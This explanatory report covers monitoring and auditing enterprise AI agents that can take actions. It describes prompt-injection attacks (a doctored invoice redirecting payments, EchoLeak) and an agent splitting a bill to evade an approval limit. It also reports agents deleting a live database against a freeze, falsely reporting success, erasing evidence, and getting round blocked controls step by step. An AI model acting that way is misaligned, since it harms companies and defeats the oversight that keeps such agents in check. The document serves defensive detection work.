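# Detecting anomalous behaviour in enterprise AI agents that can take actions

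## What changes when an enterprise assistant is given the right to act?

An enterprise AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to choose the steps in a task and carry them out through other software, such as a customer database, mail server or payment system. Companies use agents to diagnose network faults, write code, answer customers and process paperwork. Detecting anomalous behaviour means recording what an agent does and identifying the runs that depart from what whoever set the task authorised. Security teams have long monitored employees' accounts and ordinary programs in a similar way. Agents are harder to monitor because an ordinary program follows the same written instructions every time, while an agent works out its steps anew for each task, partly from text that strangers may have written.

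Many enterprise assistants only read and summarise. An employee asks a question, the assistant searches the company's documents, and the employee decides what to do with the answer. The agents discussed here also have action rights, meaning permission to change something outside the conversation, such as a record, a payment, a file or a setting. Both systems can use the same language model, but the company connects it to different tools and permissions.

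### How an agent works

The language model only produces text. A surrounding program gives it the task, the company's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model then writes a request in a fixed format, naming a tool and the arguments it needs, such as an invoice number. The program passes the request to the tool and adds the result to the running text, which the model reads before writing its next request. A tool call is one such request, together with its arguments and result. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

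*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes a case from Oracle's cloud division. A ticket reports that clients cannot connect to a database, and this alone is enough to start the agent. The agent retrieves passages from the company's manual for such faults and plans a series of checks. One check shows that two servers are working normally and a third is not accepting connections. The agent then drops its first plan, decides without an engineer to investigate the third server, and concludes that the machine ran out of memory. Vispute and Kadam point out that the human operator of a supervised assistant watches the work and can later recall why it went as it did. An autonomous agent can finish in seconds with nobody watching and pass its output straight to another system.

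The Oracle agent had permission only to read monitoring data, so a wrong diagnosis would not by itself have altered anything. An agent with permission to write could make changes based on a wrong diagnosis.

### One unpaid invoice, handled twice

Suppose a supplier emails a company's accounts department to ask why an £18,400 invoice is a month overdue. A clerk asks a read-only assistant, which searches the mailbox and the ledger, finds that the invoice is on hold because the quantity billed does not match the purchase order, and drafts a reply. The assistant may get this wrong, for example by picking up a different invoice from the same supplier or missing a note that explains the mismatch. But the error is only in a draft, and it does damage only if the clerk believes it and acts on it.

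The same email could instead go to an agent that can edit records and schedule payments. The agent looks up the invoice and finds the hold. It opens the delivery note, which shows the full quantity, and releases the hold. The copy of the invoice attached to the email lists a new bank account number, so the agent updates the supplier's record to match. It then schedules the payment and writes to the supplier that the money is on its way. The agent had permission to take each of these steps. Together they save the clerk twenty minutes if the email is genuine, but redirect £18,400 if a fraudster sent it.

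Some of these steps are easier to reverse than others. An accountant can restore the old bank details if the system kept them, and can cancel a scheduled payment until the bank executes it. Once the money has left, recovery depends on the banks and the recipient. An email can't be undone once the supplier has read it. An agent can also work through a queue quickly enough to repeat one misreading across every overdue invoice before an employee next opens the ledger. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, says four kinds of step should wait for human approval because they are irreversible: deletions, payments, access changes and external communications. This one routine enquiry involves two of them.

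### Whose permissions the agent uses

Every system the agent uses must identify the account making each request. Companies arrange this in two main ways. They can give the agent its own account, with a separate password or digital key and its own permissions. Or they can let it work by delegation, under the identity of the user it serves. The agent can then reach whatever that user can reach, and the payment system's log may show the clerk's name beside a payment the clerk never saw. Delegation can also involve several steps. In the Oracle example, an automatic trigger starts the task, an on-call engineering team delegates its authority, and the agent acts under a read-only role.

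Many companies do not clearly separate AI agents from human users. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* cites a 2026 survey, commissioned by the identity-security vendor Aembit, in which 68% of organisations could not accurately tell agent activity from human activity. Just over half of respondents said agents at least occasionally inherit access meant for people or other systems.

Separating accounts cleanly would help an investigator work out who did what, but would not show whether an action was right. Login and permission checks establish which account is calling and whether it may schedule payments, but not why it is making this payment. The request that reaches the bank has the same form whether the agent is settling a real debt or obeying a fraudster. Attackers have good reason to work from inside valid accounts. Salt Security (2026), which sells protection for the interfaces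 programs use to call one another (APIs), reports that 99% of the attack attempts it analysed came from authenticated sources. This is the vendor's own figure and does not separate agents from other callers, so it supports only the general point that a valid login is weak evidence of good intent.

### How an agent comes to be misdirected

The fraudulent invoice is an example of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The planted text can be much more direct than a changed account number, such as an instruction in white type on a white page to update the bank details and not mention it. The attack works because the model receives the user's request, the company's rules and the supplier's email as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from correspondence.

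An agent can go wrong without any attacker. A clerk who types "clear the overdue invoices for this supplier" may want the agent to pay them, but the agent marks them as settled instead. The clerk may also name the wrong supplier. An administrator can misconfigure the agent by connecting it to the live ledger instead of the test copy, or by leaving it with approval rights that it needed only during set-up.

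An outsider who steals an agent's credentials, such as its digital key, gains its permissions without having to persuade the agent to do anything. They can send requests directly, and the receiving systems will accept them as the agent's own. Akeyless, which sells credential management, surveyed 400 IT and security leaders for *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026). Of those surveyed, 61% had revoked or replaced agent credentials because they suspected exposure. Respondents put the average time to detect a compromised agent at 14 hours, which is a long time for an agent that schedules payments in seconds.

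The remaining cause is persistence after a refusal. If the payment tool rejects the £18,400 because any sum above £10,000 needs a second approver, a well-behaved agent stops and asks. An agent that keeps looking for a way to finish the task might instead schedule two payments of £9,200, each under the limit. Cragg attributes such conduct to systems that optimise for completing the task without reliably grasping boundaries an employee would take for granted, and he adds that an agent sometimes reports afterwards that all went well. In *Poll*, Sutter lists cases that fellow software engineers have described to him, including agents that made tool calls after being explicitly ordered to take no action and agents that deleted live company data. These anecdotes don't establish how often such failures happen, but they do show why a written instruction to the agent cannot be the only barrier.

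Several causes of anomalous behaviour can also combine in one run. A planted instruction does more harm when an administrator has granted the agent too much access, and a persistent agent will find a configuration error that an agent that stopped sooner would never have encountered.

### Read-only access can still leak

An assistant can be unsafe even without the right to act. In January 2025 researchers at the start-up Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that an attacker needed only to email an employee hidden instructions for Copilot. The employee did not have to click on anything. Copilot read the message while scanning the mailbox, followed the instructions, gathered sensitive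 material from internal files and hid where the instructions had come from.

Copilot's access controls did not prevent this. They limit each employee to his or her own data, but that data can include sensitive content, as heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* notes. The software developer Simon Willison had seen the same pattern in a dozen earlier products, where planted instructions made the system fetch private data and put it into the address of a web link, which carried the data to the attacker's server. Willison (2025) attributes the danger to the combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A "read-only" assistant may be unable to change the company's records, but it can still send information out if its output can trigger a request to an outside server, whether or not anyone thought of that as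 an action right.

Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, found further problems in May and closed it before Aim published its findings on 11 June. It rated EchoLeak critical and said no customers had been harmed. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that the underlying weakness was that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that a lasting fix would need either extra controls around the model or a new design. A patch to one product leaves that weakness in place, and later events support his view to some extent. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search. One click on a genuine Microsoft link could have exposed a user's emails, calendar entries and files, The Next Web reported. Microsoft patched that flaw too, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability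 in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026).

### How many companies use agents, and how often they misfire

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest recent figures on deployment, drawn from an online survey of 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June. It defines an agent as a system that acts in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on its own. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Chatbots remain much more common, with 47% of respondents saying their organisations were scaling them across the enterprise, against about 20% for agents. The figures for individual departments are lower still, and IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*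 gives a high of 12% for IT and a low of 3% for manufacturing.

McKinsey's percentages cover agents with very different powers, from ones that file documents to ones that move money. Two other surveys give some indication of how much freedom companies allow their agents. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported by The Paypers, 13% of organisations ran fully autonomous agents, while 53% let agents work alone on low-risk tasks and required human review for the rest. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year ago. The two results are compatible, because a company that dropped the approval step only for refunds under £50 would belong to the 70% but be far from full autonomy.

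Evidence on how often agents overstep comes mostly from companies that sell protection against it. Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals, and 49.8% said they had confirmed or suspected an unintended, unexpected or unauthorised action by an agent in the past 12 months. ITPro reports that more than half of that group described an unauthorised call or transaction to an outside system, and that over four in ten said an agent had modified or deleted data. The 49.8% figure combines suspected and confirmed cases, so the share of organisations with a confirmed incident could be much lower.

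Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, found a higher figure in a study for Cequence Security, another vendor of API and agent protection. According to TechInformed, 65% of the 202 respondents said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. The 65% consists of 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who reported a near miss, which somebody caught before it did material harm. EMA did not break the effects down by severity, so the 29% could include both brief disruptions and large financial losses. All respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points.

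The EMA study is more informative about permissions, because respondents are better placed to know their own set-up than whether an agent misbehaved unnoticed. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited new agents to the access their task required. Only 34% checked an agent's authorisation when it attempted an action.

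Other vendor-funded surveys report similar figures. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, puts the share at 53%, and in the Akeyless survey 67% suspected that agents had reached data beyond their intended scope. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questions differ and every sponsor benefits from a high number. All four surveys also count organisations rather than agent runs. A company whose agents overstepped once in a million tasks gives the same answer as one whose agents overstep every day, so a security team cannot use these percentages to estimate how many of its next thousand runs will go wrong.

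## How can permitted actions add up to something nobody authorised?

A permission check covers one request at a time, but the person who set the task had an overall outcome in mind. A manager who tells an agent to process the week's invoices wants the company to pay real suppliers what it owes them, and the accounting system's permissions don't describe that outcome.

An agent's trajectory is the ordered series of its tool calls and their results during one task. A trajectory is a misdirected sequence if every call passes the permission check, but together the calls produce an outcome that the person or body that set the task did not authorise.

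Researchers use several names for this problem. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in which each step satisfies its own policy but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy that governs it. The policies it considers are written company rules, such as spending limits. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider standard that also covers whether the actions stay within the user's task and whether the agent discloses only what its purpose allows. The wider standard suits agents better because a task can rule out an outcome that no written policy covers, but it is also harder to apply. For example, the instruction "Process the week's invoices" leaves open whether the agent may pay a bill early to get a discount, and two reasonable managers could disagree.

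### A constructed example

In this invented example, a manufacturer's procurement agent is allowed to read suppliers' emails, edit their bank details, enter invoices, approve invoices up to €10,000 and schedule payment of approved invoices. The finance manager must approve any invoice above €10,000. A clerk tells the agent to process the week's invoices. One of them, for €45,000, is a doctored copy that a fraudster sent in a real supplier's name. At the foot of the page, the fraudster has added a new bank account and an instruction to enter the invoice in five equal parts. The agent follows the instruction and makes 17 tool calls.

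| Calls | What the agent does | Why the permission check allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bill for €45,000 | It may read suppliers' emails |
| 2 | Changes the supplier's bank account | It may edit bank details |
| 3–7 | Enters five invoices of €9,000 | It may enter invoices |
| 8–12 | Approves each invoice | €9,000 is below €10,000 |
| 13–17 | Schedules payment of each invoice | Each invoice has an approval |

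The supplier's record now lists the fraudster's account, and €45,000 is on its way there. The run went wrong in two separate ways. Splitting the bill would have taken a decision away from the finance manager even if the new account had been genuine. If the agent had entered the bill whole, the finance manager might have stopped that payment, but with the account changed, the payment for the next small invoice would still have gone to the fraudster.

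### Why a test on single steps fails

Each of the 16 changes in the table could also occur in honest work. Suppliers do change banks, and one that delivers every day may send five bills of €9,000 in a week. Suppose every kind of step, including the amounts involved, is equally common in good and bad runs. A test that checks one step at a time gives the same result wherever the same step occurs, so if it flags 30% of the steps in bad runs, it also flags 30% of the steps in good ones. Making the test stricter raises both percentages equally. If one step in a thousand belongs to a bad run, one alarm in a thousand will be correct, the same rate an auditor would get by picking steps at random.

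Using a more capable model to test each step would not help, because the information is missing from its input. Kurady and colleagues write that a monitor confined to one step has "not a weak signal but none at all". A security team could add up the alarms over a whole run, but it would then be testing the sequence rather than single steps.

The argument is weaker when a bad run contains a step that is rarer in honest work, as real ones often do, because a single-step test can detect that step. The manufacturer could hold every change of bank details until an employee has phoned the supplier. That would stop the money being diverted, but it would delay every genuine change and would not stop the split bill. A single-step test's accuracy falls towards chance as the steps in a bad run become more like those in everyday work.

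Kurady and colleagues consider an insurer that must refer any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the account passes the check and goes forward for an automatic quote. A later document adds a valid claim for $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000, and the workflow does not repeat the check. Running the check at the end would solve this case. But a workflow may have limits on several quantities that become final at different points, and then no single late position works for all of them. A check that carries a running total from earlier steps can work, but it already evaluates the trajectory rather than a single step.

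### Order, quantity, combination and purpose

*AGATE* (2026), a proposal for defending agents while they run, attributes the difference between a harmless and a harmful series of operations to their order, arguments and authorisation. In the procurement example, the most visible sign is the total, since five approvals of €9,000 together exceed a limit that none exceeds alone. Kurady and colleagues describe a smaller case, in which a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day but makes three purchases of $90, for a total of $270. Small changes can also add up when no money is spent. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that divides up capacity on a 5G mobile network and gradually lowers the priority of the part reserved for public safety. Each reallocation passes its check, but together they cause the network to miss its required recovery time.

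Order matters when information moves from one place to another. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes two permitted tools, one that queries a database and one that updates projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The system blocks the sequence if records from the database would flow into the GitHub update. If the agent had updated GitHub before querying the database, that update would not have contained those records. The combination of tools matters too. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) points out that a program for reading files and a program for sending web requests can each pass a security review, yet an agent with both can read an internal document and send it to an outside server.

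Purpose is the hardest of these to check, and for one kind of purpose violation even a full record of the run is not enough. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy slots affect which times it offers. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday at ten and at two. The assistant offers ten o'clock if the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, but two o'clock if it is a confidential interview. Each offer is correct on its own, but the choice between them depends on information the assistant was not supposed to use, and an outsider who knew the pattern could learn about the interview.

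Under their formal rule, two runs with the same request and the same free and busy times must make the same disclosures. A single run can't break the rule, so a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can never raise an alarm about this rule. The company has to either compare runs or accept false alarms, for instance by blocking every message the assistant sends after reading the reasons. When the agent's choices vary by chance, as a language model's usually do, comparing runs gives only statistical evidence. None of the six guardrails (protective filters for agents) that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

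They also tested nine language models as judges of such a case. When given one action at a time, the models approved nearly everything and blocked the bad case about as often as a harmless one. The same models flagged the problem when given the two runs together. The impossibility result is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. A monitor with enough information can detect, within one run, most of the other violations that Pandey and colleagues define, including actions outside the task and disclosures that exceed the user's consent only in total. The procurement fraud is also detectable this way, because one complete record contains both the original bill and the five invoices.

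Real models do produce such sequences in tests. In Pandey and colleagues' live test, an agent built on a model with publicly available weights exceeded the user's consent through a series of permitted steps in 22 of 60 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to a half. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that took the combination into account eliminated the failures. The rate also depends on the model. In a separate offline audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of failure the researchers tried. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, measures harm that comes from a series of individually plausible actions instead of one obviously unsafe command. The rate of such harm averaged 21.0% across the models and ranged from 5.7% to 37.6%. These figures show that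 the failure is common under test conditions, but they don't give a rate for a company's own agents, because benchmark tasks are not a sample of ordinary office work.

### Anomalous, misdirected and malicious

A run is anomalous if it is unusual compared with a baseline, a description of the agent's normal behaviour. It is misdirected if the task did not authorise its result, and malicious if somebody intended harm. Any of these can occur without the others, although security products often treat an anomaly as a sign of an attack.

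An agent that pays 60 suppliers in one afternoon because the office closes for Christmas is behaving anomalously but properly. If an administrator connected an agent to an outdated supplier list on its first day, the agent may have sent payments to the wrong account every month since. Its baseline includes the error, so the next wrong payment will not look unusual. A fraudster can also attack an agent without misdirecting its run, as would have happened if the procurement agent had ignored the planted line and sent the €45,000 bill to the finance manager.

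Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, builds these distinctions into a proposed monitoring system. Each finding records which expectation a run departed from and how good the evidence is, but does not infer that anyone attacked or compromised the agent. He also warns that an action's technical success does not prove that anyone authorised it. The working paper is conceptual and does not test detection. Separating departures from attacks is still useful because the remedies differ, such as replacing a stolen key or correcting a wrong supplier list. Labelling both as attacks sends the investigator looking for an intruder who may not exist.

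Several components can misdirect a case without malice while each does its job. Kurady and colleagues describe an invented insurance workflow in which an application with three or more serious exceptions must go to a senior reviewer. The first component finds four. Another clears one by treating two addresses as the same property, a third clears one by matching an old loss to a claim already on file, and a fourth dismisses a difference in floor area as too small to matter. The final check counts one exception and lets the application through. Each decision is defensible and within the component's remit, but together they keep the application from reaching a senior reviewer. No component is clearly to blame, because which one takes the count below three depends on the order in which they run.

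A single agent can produce the same effect by persisting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model took steps that could each look acceptable on their own but together reached a result the company's controls had blocked. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and began monitoring whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

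Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The connection used an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one application work inside another without a password. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took Drift customers' tokens.

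*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The attacker exported large volumes of data and searched them for passwords and keys. The attack did not rely on a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

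Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the requests. On 12 August the attacker logged in with the stolen credential and listed the types of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account. Over the next two days the attacker retrieved some case data, counted accounts and users, studied how support staff handled cases and looked up the limits on requests. On 16 August the attacker counted the support cases. The next day the attacker copied their text in a bulk export that took just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare learned of the theft only on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Cloudflare reconstructed the sequence from the remaining logs and found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text.

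Like a misdirected sequence, the theft used requests that worked because the credential was valid, and it produced a result Cloudflare had never authorised. But the attacker chose the steps, not Drift's language model, so a monitor watching only the agent's own trajectory would have had nothing to examine. Single events could also have raised an alarm. After the theft, Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known list of internet addresses and that they should treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. Both addresses in Cloudflare's timeline appear on Salesloft's list of malicious ones, so a check on the source address could have flagged the login on 12 August, five days before the bulk export. However, customers may not have known what to look for at the time.

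### The Replit database deletion

Replit's agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application when it deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and repeated the instruction in capital letters. The agent could still delete the data because testing and live use shared one database. SaaStr says it had not realised this.

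The deletion fits part of the definition. The agent had the technical right to delete the records, but Lemkin had not authorised the result. Nobody in Fortune's (2025) account suggests that an attacker was involved, so there is no sign of malice. But a single destructive command did the damage, and a single-step rule could have caught it if the permission system had included the freeze. SaaStr says Replit's design made a real freeze impossible to enforce. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and live databases, which works without analysing earlier steps.

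The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. It wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results. A language model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is true, so this one is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

A monitor that followed the whole session might still have raised an alarm before the database was deleted. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that, before he discovered the deletion, Lemkin complained of fake data and fake reports that covered up faults. Lemkin's posts, his screenshots of the agent's messages and Masad's statement are not enough to tell whether a monitor would have caught the problem in time, because they do not give the full order of tool calls and results.

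## What must be recorded before misdirection can be seen?

As the Replit case shows, both a monitor working during the run and a later investigator can judge only what a program recorded at the time. Many companies record too little. In the Salt Labs survey, only 12.5% could consistently trace an agent's complete path.

A trace is the record of a trajectory. It must contain enough information to compare what the agent did with what the task authorised, or it can't reveal a misdirected sequence of actions. The table uses as its example the procurement agent that split a €45,000 bill and paid it to a fraudster.

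| Field | In the procurement run | What it makes detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Task as given | "Process the week's invoices" | Actions that the task did not call for |
| Agent, and the person it acts for | The procurement agent, for a named clerk | Stolen credentials; an agent using authority its user lacks |
| Tool and arguments | Schedule payment, €9,000, new account | Split sums and wrong recipients |
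| Result returned | The text of the doctored bill | Planted instructions; the origin of the new account number |
| Order and time | Bank details changed before five payments | Sequences that do harm in one order only; breaches of daily limits |
| Approvals | Five by the agent, none by the finance manager | Missing, expired or reused approvals |
| Sub-agents | None here, but an agent can hand part of a task to another | Permissions passed on too widely; the original source of an action |
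| Policy version | The €10,000 limit in force that day | Breaches of the rule that applied at the time |

Results take up a lot of space and often contain confidential text, but the procurement fraud is hard to recognise without them. The arguments alone show a change of bank account followed by five payments of €9,000. The results show that the new account number and the instruction to split the bill came from the same attachment.

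The company also has to store the task separately from the text the model is working on. On long runs, the program around the model often replaces older text with a summary to save space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which such summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the restrictions users had set. If the summary omits a clerk's instruction not to change any bank details, a monitor that reads only the summary can't detect that the agent broke that instruction.

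Each approval needs its own identifier and a count of how many times the agent has used it. Otherwise, an agent that restarts after a crash may make the same payment twice on one approval, and a reviewer could not detect the error from a log that contains only the word "approved".

### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a log cannot show whether an agent followed a rule if it lacks a field needed to check that rule. For example, a company may require the finance manager to approve any invoice above €10,000 before payment. Checking this requires the amount, the approver's identity and the order of approval and payment. If none of the relevant entries names the approver, the log cannot show whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains.

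One paper sets five requirements for a record of an agent's run. The record must describe each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it, and cover the whole run, including refusals, retries and approvals. It must let a machine determine whether the run complied with policy. It must also connect each action to the chain of users, agents and tools responsible for it, and be protected against undetected changes. To show why the record must cover the whole run, the paper gives the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, that the agent reworded it, and that an employee approved the second version. An auditor reading this log could not tell whether the email was ordinary or an attempt to get round the check.

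Existing logs often omit information needed to detect misdirection. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed agent logs through a rule-checking monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so for rules that depended on earlier events, the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. It caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

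Shah and Kathrotia also compared recording formats on 240 runs, planting a fault in 120 of them. A log of only tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults and raised no false alarms. A log in OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing software, revealed 23.3% but led to false alarms on 35% of the harmless runs. Their own format, which also tracks what enters and leaves the agent's memory and summaries, revealed 98.3% with no false alarms. However, they chose the faults themselves, including several kinds that occur outside what a log of tool calls covers. The test confirms that a detector misses faults that were not recorded, but its percentages do not predict performance on a company's own agents.

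### Where to capture the record

A company can get its record of a run from the agent's own report, a gateway, the receiving system or the endpoint. Each covers a different part of the run and can fail in its own way.

The agent's report is the easiest record to obtain and the least reliable. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates an agent's plan and report, which the agent wrote, from the log of tool calls it executed. The text can be wrong even when the agent has invented nothing. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its code to the wrong branch and reported "Done", although the requested delivery had not happened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58%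 of the misalignment episodes found. This figure does not give the rate of false reports across all sessions. An attacker can also corrupt the report by planting an instruction not to mention a step.

A gateway is a relay between an agent and its tools that can record or block every tool call passing through it. It records each request as sent and each result as returned, so the record doesn't depend on what the agent later writes. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the program running the agent's tools issue a signed receipt for each call. If the agent's report includes a call with no receipt, the agent invented that call. A receipt for a call that the report never mentions points to an omission. Receipts also expose misreported results, such as a claim that a search returned five results when the receipt records three. But a gateway misses any action that bypasses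 it, such as a command on the agent's own machine that contacts a server directly. It also can't confirm that a bank carried out a payment the next morning.

The receiving system, such as the ledger or the bank, has the best evidence that a change took effect. It usually has no record of the task or the email that prompted the change, and if the agent acts on a clerk's behalf, the log may name the clerk instead of the agent. An intruder with enough access can also delete evidence there, as the Drift attacker did by removing the export job from Cloudflare's Salesforce account.

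The endpoint is the machine on which the agent runs. Software there can record commands and changes to files, including ones that never pass through a gateway. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in folders where a planted file could run in place of a genuine software component. In most trials where the planted code ran, the final report did not mention the security problem, and some reports that did mention it falsely denied that the code had run. The code left a marker file. One model, gpt-5.6-luna, deleted this file in one trial and overwrote it in another, but independent file-system logs still showed that the code had run. Endpoint records contain little business meaning. They may show a connection to the accounting system without showing that the payment went to the wrong supplier. An agent or intruder with administrator rights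 could also switch the recording off.

Combining sources helps if they can't all fail together. Two logs on the same server provide weaker confirmation, because one break-in or outage can affect both. Vispute and Kadam place separate recorders on the agent's tool connections, commands and files, and write the results to a folder that the agent can read but not change. After the run, another program compares these logs with the agent's account and scores how well they agree, from 0 to 1. In their deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn.

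### Why saved states do not preserve reasons

Even a complete record of an agent's actions may not show why the agent took them. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file deletion, which would look the same in a low-level log whether the agent was following a user's request or a planted instruction.

Many agent systems save their state after every step so that they can resume after a crash. The saved state contains the messages, tool calls and results so far. Vispute and Kadam argue that this is generally not enough to reliably reconstruct the agent's reasons in a form that can be compared across runs. In their database example, one agent checks a server's connection service because it is working through every layer of the system in order, while another makes the same check because it recognised a code in the error message. The tool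 calls and results are identical, and the model's messages may not state either reason. The messages may also leave out what the agent concluded from a result or how that changed its plan, and their wording varies between models.

One proposal is an Agent Execution Record, in which the agent at each step fills in fixed fields for what it intends, what it concludes from the result and how that conclusion affects its plan. The record also includes who delegated the task, which versions of the model and instructions were in use, and which retrieved passages the model received.

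This makes reasons easier to search and compare, but they may still be false. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent may write a coherent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its decision. The procurement agent could record "supplier has changed banks" as its reason for editing the account, and the entry would look sensible. The recorded source of the account number is better evidence because an investigator can check it without relying on the agent's explanation. Stated reasons are still useful when actions contradict them, for instance when an agent claims to have ruled out a network fault but never ran a network test.

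### Making changes to the log visible

An attacker who can edit the log can hide a misdirected sequence. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In the prototype log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), each entry contains the previous entry's hash, and the program calculates the new entry's hash from that hash and the new entry's contents. If someone changes the payment in entry 12, the hash recalculated from that entry no longer matches the one stored with it or the copy in entry 13. Deleting an entry also breaks the chain.

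Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions in which operators can copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. The last hash in a rewritten chain would then not match the copy. Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: no protection, logs that only allow additions, hash-chained logs, and logs with digital signatures that an outsider can verify.

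None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the program wrote it, or reveal an event that no program recorded. If the procurement agent bypassed the gateway, the gateway's log would be intact but would not include the payment.

### When a missing record counts as evidence

If the log contains no approval for a €45,000 payment, the finance manager may never have approved it, or the log may have failed to capture her approval. To distinguish these possibilities, Brömme proposes separating events, records and observations. An event is something that happens, such as the manager clicking "approve". A record is a technical trace of the event, such as a row in a database. An observation is the result of checking one or more records and putting them into a standard form that includes the event type, actor, object, time, source and policy version.

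The monitor has a list of events that policy requires and checks whether each observation fits one of them. The answer can be true, false or unknown. Brömme judges visibility separately, and counts it as sufficient only if every required source was working, covered that type of event and had no known gap at the time, and if the identities and times are clear enough to rely on.

Each required event then receives one of four states. It is observed if a valid match exists, and unobserved if no match exists even though visibility was sufficient. It is violated if reliable observations establish that the opposite happened, for example that the manager refused. It is unknown if it is still unclear whether a valid match exists or whether visibility was sufficient.

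Here is an invented case in which five events are due for one large invoice:

| Event due | Evidence | State |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the invoice | Entries in the gateway log and the ledger | Observed |
| Warehouse confirms delivery | Signed note in the stock system | Observed |
| Employee phones the supplier about the new account | Complete phone log with no such call | Unobserved |
| Finance manager approves | Approvals log out of service for an hour | Unknown |
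| Bank accepts the payment order | Receipt from the bank | Observed |

Brömme's match ratio is the number of observed events divided by the number due, here 3/5. An event is due once something has triggered it and its deadline or place in the sequence makes it testable, so a check at the end of the month does not lower the ratio before then. If the approvals log recovers and shows that the manager approved, the ratio rises to 4/5. If it shows that she refused, the state changes from unknown to violated but the ratio stays at 3/5, although the case is now much more serious. Brömme therefore wants unobserved, violated and unknown events reported separately alongside the ratio. An unobserved event may still have happened, since the employee could have called the supplier from a private mobile.

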